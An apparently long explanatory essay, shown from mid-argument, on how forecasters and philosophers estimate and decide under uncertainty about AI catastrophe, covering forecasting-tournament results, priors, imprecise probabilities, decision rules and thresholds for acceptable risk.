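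The finding would widen the gap between the two people. The gap shrinks only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Whether to expect it to shrink depends on whose probabilities one uses. Using Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent person cannot expect evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. Using Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points.

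A low starting probability limits the chance a sceptic can consistently give to later reaching a much higher one. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The median sceptic would have gone to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions on a logarithmic scale, partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. So the choice of scale also affects which evidence looks worth collecting.

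Participants disagreed about what the same result would mean. Most thought finding the abilities would be bad news, but one concerned participant said it would be slightly reassuring if evaluators were good enough to discover them by 2030. Another couldn't tell whether that reassurance would outweigh the sign that dangerous AI was coming sooner.

Other questions were likely to widen the gap. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would, by 2030, halve their probabilities of catastrophe. A concerned participant called Riley would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to about 34% if they didn't, while a sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

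The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

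The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Eight weeks of argument hardly changed how much weight anyone gave these competing reference classes.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project says that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is strong evidence that the argument is weak. Another points out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on long arguments, while people who expect continuity can cite the historical record. How much weight the first comment deserves depends on how well the sceptics have forecast questions about AI.

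### Accuracy on short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

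This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust them less about whether such AI would kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the tournament had often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, so the short-run results gave little help in choosing between their long-run views. The essay's worry about evidential screening was well founded in this respect.

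The effect on a combined estimate is also small. Equally weighting the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, gives 1.7%. Giving the experts twice the weight raises this to 2.1%.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Even if researchers eventually build a detailed model of AI catastrophe and have good data for every parameter, the model could be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk is the probability of the event given that the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk is an average of this figure and the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound or flawed, as in the earlier example of a picture of AI that implied a 99% chance of catastrophe.

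In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in an argument is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model based on a good theory, or a mistake in the calculation. Calculation errors are common. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found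 that about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

A small chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is flawed barely changes a moderate estimate, so Ord and colleagues mainly apply their argument to tiny risks, such as an accident at a particle collider. But models of AI catastrophe are far less well established than the physics of particle collisions, so correcting for possible flaws can matter for them even when the estimate is moderate.

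| Model's probability | Chance the model is badly wrong | Result if the risk is then 1% | Result if the risk is then 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.5% | 15% |

The probability of catastrophe given that the model is wrong has to come from a prior. In the second row, two people who use the same model and give it a 50% chance of being wrong still state probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 20.

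A second, independent argument would make the conclusion depend much less on the prior. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But arguments about AI are rarely that independent. Many assume, for example, that future systems will work much like today's language models, and could all fail if that is wrong.

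## Imprecise probabilities and decisions made with a range

Someone who sees no good reason to prefer one prior to another can avoid choosing by using an imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. When new evidence arrives, the person applies Bayes' theorem to each distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion.

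In the takeoff example, someone who holds all three priors (uniform on duration, log-uniform, and uniform on speed) gives catastrophe a lower probability of 15% and an upper probability of 55%. A person who thinks in durations and a person who thinks in speeds would hold the same set of priors, because switching quantities only swaps the two uniform priors.

However, three priors don't cover every change of scale. A prior flat on the square of the duration gives 10.5%, which is outside the range. Including every prior on the duration widens the range to 10–60%, and its endpoints are just the risks the example assumed for slow and fast takeoffs.

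### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, the statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, a set of priors for counting events. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) explains it with Walley's example of a bag of marbles of unknown colours. The first six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble of each colour, so the chance that the next marble is red depends on how many colours are listed. It is 25% if the list is "red" and "not red", 22% with three colours and 12.5% with ten.

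Walley instead fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, and considers every way of dividing them among the categories. If an event has happened a times in n trials, its probability on the next trial ranges from

a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s)

The lower figure comes from assigning none of the imaginary observations to the event, and the upper figure comes from assigning all of them. With s = 1, the chance of a red marble is 14–29%, however long the list of colours is.

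The table applies the model to the 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe.

| s | Catastrophe in the next year | Catastrophe in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.4% | 0 to 52% |
| 2 | 0 to 2.8% | 0 to 77% |

The ranges stay the same when catastrophe is divided into extinction and disempowerment, a split that doubled the Jeffreys figure for the next year. They also don't depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data. With s = 1, they contain the estimates from the Laplace, Jeffreys and Haldane priors.

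The model still requires a choice of s, and Bernard suggests 1 or 2. The value of s is the number of trials needed to halve the width of the range, which starts at 0–100%. If s is very large, the range hardly narrows, and if s is close to zero, the model approaches Haldane's prior. The model also treats the 70 years as identical trials, so it doesn't address the objection that early AI programs could not have harmed anyone.

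### Gott's doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Richard Gott used a single prior to predict how long humanity will last. Suppose someone is the rth person ever born, and N people will be born in total. Gott treats every birth rank from 1 to N as equally likely and uses a log-uniform prior for N. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that N exceeds x is then r/x, so there is a 95% chance that N is at most 20r. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, then on these assumptions humanity will probably end before the total reaches 2 trillion.

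Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, objects that this derives a prediction from ignorance. He replaces Gott's prior with a set of priors that fall at different rates as N rises, and concludes that the set gives no upper limit for N.

The set of priors he uses doesn't have this effect. Its densities are proportional to 1/N^γ, with γ above 1, and they give a 95% limit of r · 20^(1/γ), which is always below Gott's 20r. But the conclusion does hold for a set that includes priors that are flat up to a very high maximum, M. Such a prior gives a 95% limit of about 700r if M is 1,000r, and about 500,000r if M is 1,000,000r. If M can be arbitrarily large, the set gives no upper limit.

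### Sets that never learn

A set of probabilities wide enough to prevent unwarranted predictions can also prevent warranted ones. Suppose a set contains every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100%. Updating by Bayes' theorem leaves 0 and 100% unchanged, and for any value in between, some prior in the set leads to that value after the evidence. The range therefore stays at 0–100% regardless of what anyone discovers, which philosophers call belief inertia.

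The table shows what happens to three ranges after three independent discoveries that are each ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

| Range before | Range after |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.0001% to 99.9999% | 0.1% to nearly 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 91% to 99.999% |

Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance cannot learn from evidence, and he recommended sets of priors that are nearly as wide but can be narrowed by evidence. In his own model, for example, the range for the next trial starts at 0–100% and narrows as trials accumulate. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that nobody is ever in a state of total ignorance. Others would remove from the set any prior that made the observed evidence extremely unlikely.

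These replies work if something justifies leaving out the most extreme priors. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is general for people who include every prior compatible with their evidence. In the table, raising the bottom of the starting range from one in a million to 1% raises the bottom of the final range from 0.1% to 91%, and ignorance alone is no reason to choose one starting point over the other.

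### Ranges that widen after learning

Evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. For example, the news about OpenAI's shelved model moved Ingrid from 20% to 40% and Pavel from 20% to 10%. Someone who finds both interpretations reasonable and includes both in her set goes from exactly 20% to a range of 10–40%.

That seems acceptable, but dilation looks much stranger in a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. The three takeoff priors give probabilities of 9–91% that takeoff will last less than a year. Suppose somebody who knows the answer writes "less than a year" on one side of a fair coin and "a year or more" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with "less than a year" facing up.

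Before seeing the coin, everyone should give heads a probability of 50%. If the claim has probability p, the visible side shows it either because the claim is true and the coin landed heads, or because the claim is false and the coin landed tails. The chance of heads is now

(p/2)/[p/2 + (1 − p)/2] = p

so the probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 9–91%. If the other side had landed facing up, the chance of heads would have been 1 − p, which also ranges from 9% to 91%. White objects that a person who knows she will hold this range whatever she sees should hold it already.

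The standard reply is that the visible side is evidence about heads unless p is exactly 50%. People with different values of p would agree about the coin before the toss and disagree after it, without any of them making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two possible observations lead to different sets, even though both sets give the same range for heads. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. White's objection therefore seems weaker than it did at first, but dilation still causes trouble when people have to act.

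### Choosing between delay and deployment

The usual rule for deciding with a single probability is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A set of probabilities gives each option a range of expected values, and people have proposed several rules for comparing these ranges.

- Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. Any option that remains is permissible.
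- The worst-case rule chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

The worst-case rule explains a common pair of choices that no single probability can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. If the probability of blue is instead treated as a range from 0 to 2/3, each choice has a better worst case than its alternative.

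To apply the rules to AI, suppose that deploying an advanced system now is worth 100 units if no catastrophe follows and nothing if one does. Delaying for some years costs c units in lost benefits and halves the probability of catastrophe. If p is the probability without a delay, the expected values are

deploy now: 100(1 − p)

delay: (100 − c)(1 − p/2)

Delay has the higher expected value if p is above 2c/(100 + c). The table uses the takeoff range of 15–55% and gives the values at 15% first.

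| Cost of delay | Value of deploying | Value of delaying | Threshold for p | Maximality | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 or 45 | 88 or 69 | 10% | Delay | Delay |
| 20 | 85 or 45 | 74 or 58 | 33% | Either | Delay |
| 50 | 85 or 45 | 46 or 36 | 67% | Deploy | Deploy |

In the first and last rows, the threshold is outside the range, so people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a prior. In the middle row, the uniform prior on duration favours deploying and the uniform prior on speed favours delay.

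The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but because both options here get worse as p rises, using it amounts to setting p at 55%, the top of the range. Someone who adopted a range to avoid picking a single number would therefore still be basing the decision on one.

The comparison has to be made prior by prior, because the two ranges of values in the first row overlap even though delay is better under every prior. Interval dominance, a stricter rule, eliminates an option only if its best expected value is below another option's worst, so it would leave both options open.

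If the range had come from the imprecise Dirichlet model, maximality could never require a costly delay, because the range starts at zero.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no such rule is satisfactory. In Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a person gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10–80% and knows that she is about to be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

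Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of the bets, because bet A is attractive below 60% and bet B above 40%. But her range contains values on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule such as maximality, applied to one bet at a time, allows her to refuse both.

Policies can have the same structure. Suppose one programme is worthwhile if the risk from AI is low and another is worthwhile if it is high, and running both is better than running neither. A government that considers each programme separately could reasonably reject both.

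Elga also considers stricter rules. The bettor could act as if her probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but if her evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price for a bet. Refusing bet A could narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she would accept bet B, but then she would become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. She could also plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A, or judge the two choices together. Elga objects that bet B has the same consequences whether or not she refused bet A, so the earlier choice should not matter to someone who cares only about money.

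Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's case is incomplete. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require refusing them.

Elga conceded an exception in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the worst-case rule and can predict her own later choices will take both bets. She knows that if she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while refusing B would leave her with a worst case of −$5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and gain nothing.

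However, Elga notes that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if White's coin landed heads. Before she sees the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of $10 under every prior. After she sees it, the lowest probability of heads is 9%, so her worst case is an expected loss of $31 and she refuses to buy. She would therefore pay up to $10 not to look at the coin before deciding. A government that followed the rule might also pay to avoid a safety test whose meaning researchers dispute.

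### Where the range should end

The objection that 35% is too precise can also be made against a range of 15–55%, because its endpoints are precise too. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that if uncertainty about a probability leads to a set of probabilities, uncertainty about the set leads to a set of sets, and so on. He thinks the best place to stop is a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that how far to go depends on the purpose. People can ignore the Moon's gravity when they calculate the path of a cannonball, but not when they predict tides.

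This is a fair defence of using sets, but it doesn't determine their limits, which in the takeoff example depend on the shortest takeoff one allows. If takeoff could be as short as four days, the range for catastrophe becomes 15–60%, and if it must last at least six months, the range becomes 13–36%. When delay loses 25 units, it is better than deployment only if the probability of catastrophe is above 40%. Ruling out takeoffs of less than six months would then make deployment better under every prior, whereas with the original range the better choice depends on the prior.

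### How much risk to accept

Other researchers avoid estimating the probability and ask how high it would have to be to change the decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for the people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it could cure ageing and disease and raise this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone, x, satisfies

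(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which means that x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom finds that when waiting can make AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly, because he expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the real system.

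One of his models needs a prior because nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The prior gives equal probability to seven levels of risk (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%), which average 50%. Leaving out the three highest levels would lower the average to 19%, so the average again depends on which levels are listed, even though the paper mostly treats the risk as an input.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worries that people will quote its calculation as general support for acceleration. The paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely.

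The risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept for faster economic growth depends mainly on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. The two economists use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and a higher θ means that extra consumption loses value faster. At θ = 1 the function becomes ln C. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

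For example, suppose people consume 10 times the minimum without transformative AI and a million times the minimum with it, and that extinction has a utility of zero. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then 1 − u(10)/u(1,000,000), which is 83% if θ is 1, 32% if θ is 1.5, and 10% if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1. With those values, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might reject transformative AI if some risk remained.

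Price argues for a far lower threshold, because the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species.

One objection is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone could block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price accepts this in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times his limit.

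| Basis for the threshold | Highest acceptable risk | Choice if the risk is 15–55% |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | Launch |
| Growiec and Prettner's function, θ = 1 | 83% | Launch |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life | 33% | Depends on the prior |
| Growiec and Prettner's function, θ = 1.5 | 32% | Depends on the prior |
| Growiec and Prettner's function, θ = 2 | 10% | Do not launch |
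| Price, aviation | 0.00001% | Do not launch |

The thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 10 million. In four of the six rows, the choice of takeoff prior makes no difference, and people would do better to argue about what they value and what AI could achieve. The comparison is rough, because the thresholds apply to somewhat different choices, and Price's threshold leaves out what people would lose by going without AI.

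### Robust decision making

Analysts who use robust decision making also avoid settling on one probability. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method for problems such as water supply and climate policy. Analysts simulate each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then revise it to do reasonably well in most futures. A common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future.

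In the delay example with a cost of 20 units, deploying now has a regret of 0 if the risk is 15% and 13 if it is 55%. Delaying has a regret of 11 if the risk is 15% and 0 if it is 55%. Suppose the analysts add a shorter delay that costs 5 units and reduces the risk by a quarter.

| Plan | Regret if the risk is 15% | Regret if the risk is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 13 |
| Short delay | 0.7 | 2 |
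| Long delay | 11 | 0 |

The short delay is not the best plan at either end of the range, but it is never far from the best. This assumes that the first part of a delay achieves the most. Analysts using this method must also decide which futures to simulate. If they judge a plan by the share of simulated futures in which it fails, they are again giving every item on a list equal probability, and here the items are the simulated futures.

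### Cluelessness

The delay example counts only a few consequences. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the indirect, long-run effects of people's actions matter enormously and are very hard to predict. If people represent this uncertainty with a wide set of priors and use maximality, they may not be obliged to choose one charity over another, even when it looks far better. Anthony DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that impartial altruists are not justified in preferring any action to another.

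When the loss from delay is 5 units, delay is better than deployment by 3 to 24 units across the range of probabilities. Suppose delay also has an unknown long-run effect, perhaps on which countries end up with the most power, worth between −30 and +30 units. The advantage of delay then ranges from −27 to +54 units, so maximality permits either choice.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is not concerned by DiGiovanni's argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities, which he rejects. His reply depends on Elga's argument, which Elga has conceded does not apply to the worst-case rule. But the worst-case rule doesn't lead to paralysis either, since it ranks any two options. Cluelessness comes from combining very wide sets of probabilities with a permissive rule, and someone could reject either one. Seamus Bradley,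 who defends imprecise probabilities, still reached largely negative conclusions when he applied such rules to climate policy, because decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

### The case for a single number

A precise Bayesian can point out that people who must act behave as if they had a single probability. Someone who accepts a delay that loses 20 units acts like a person with a probability above 33%. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replies that having to choose a number doesn't give people a reason for the one they choose.

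The two kinds of belief can also lead to different behaviour. A person whose probability is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between delay and deployment, so if the loss from delay fell from 20 units to 19, she would choose to delay. Maximality would still permit a person with a range of 15–55% to choose either, because the threshold would still be inside her range.

Lassiter defends a compromise that attaches a probability to each distribution in the set. Evidence then shifts weight towards the distributions that predicted it best, so the person can learn even when starting with a very wide set. The weights also produce a single probability for decisions, which is 35% in the takeoff example if the three priors get equal weight. But the weights are themselves a prior, and equal weights make sense only if these three are the right priors to include.

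Single probabilities are also easier to test. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Such rules exist for single probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that no numerical scoring rule is strictly proper for imprecise ones. A forecasting tournament therefore cannot give forecasters the same incentive to report ranges honestly.

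Forecasters could report a best guess along with the range, as the philosopher Aidan Lyon has proposed. For takeoff, the best guess might be 35%, with a range of 15–55%. If delay means losing 20 units, it comes out ahead at the best guess, by 66 units to 65, but the range shows that another reasonable prior would reverse the choice.
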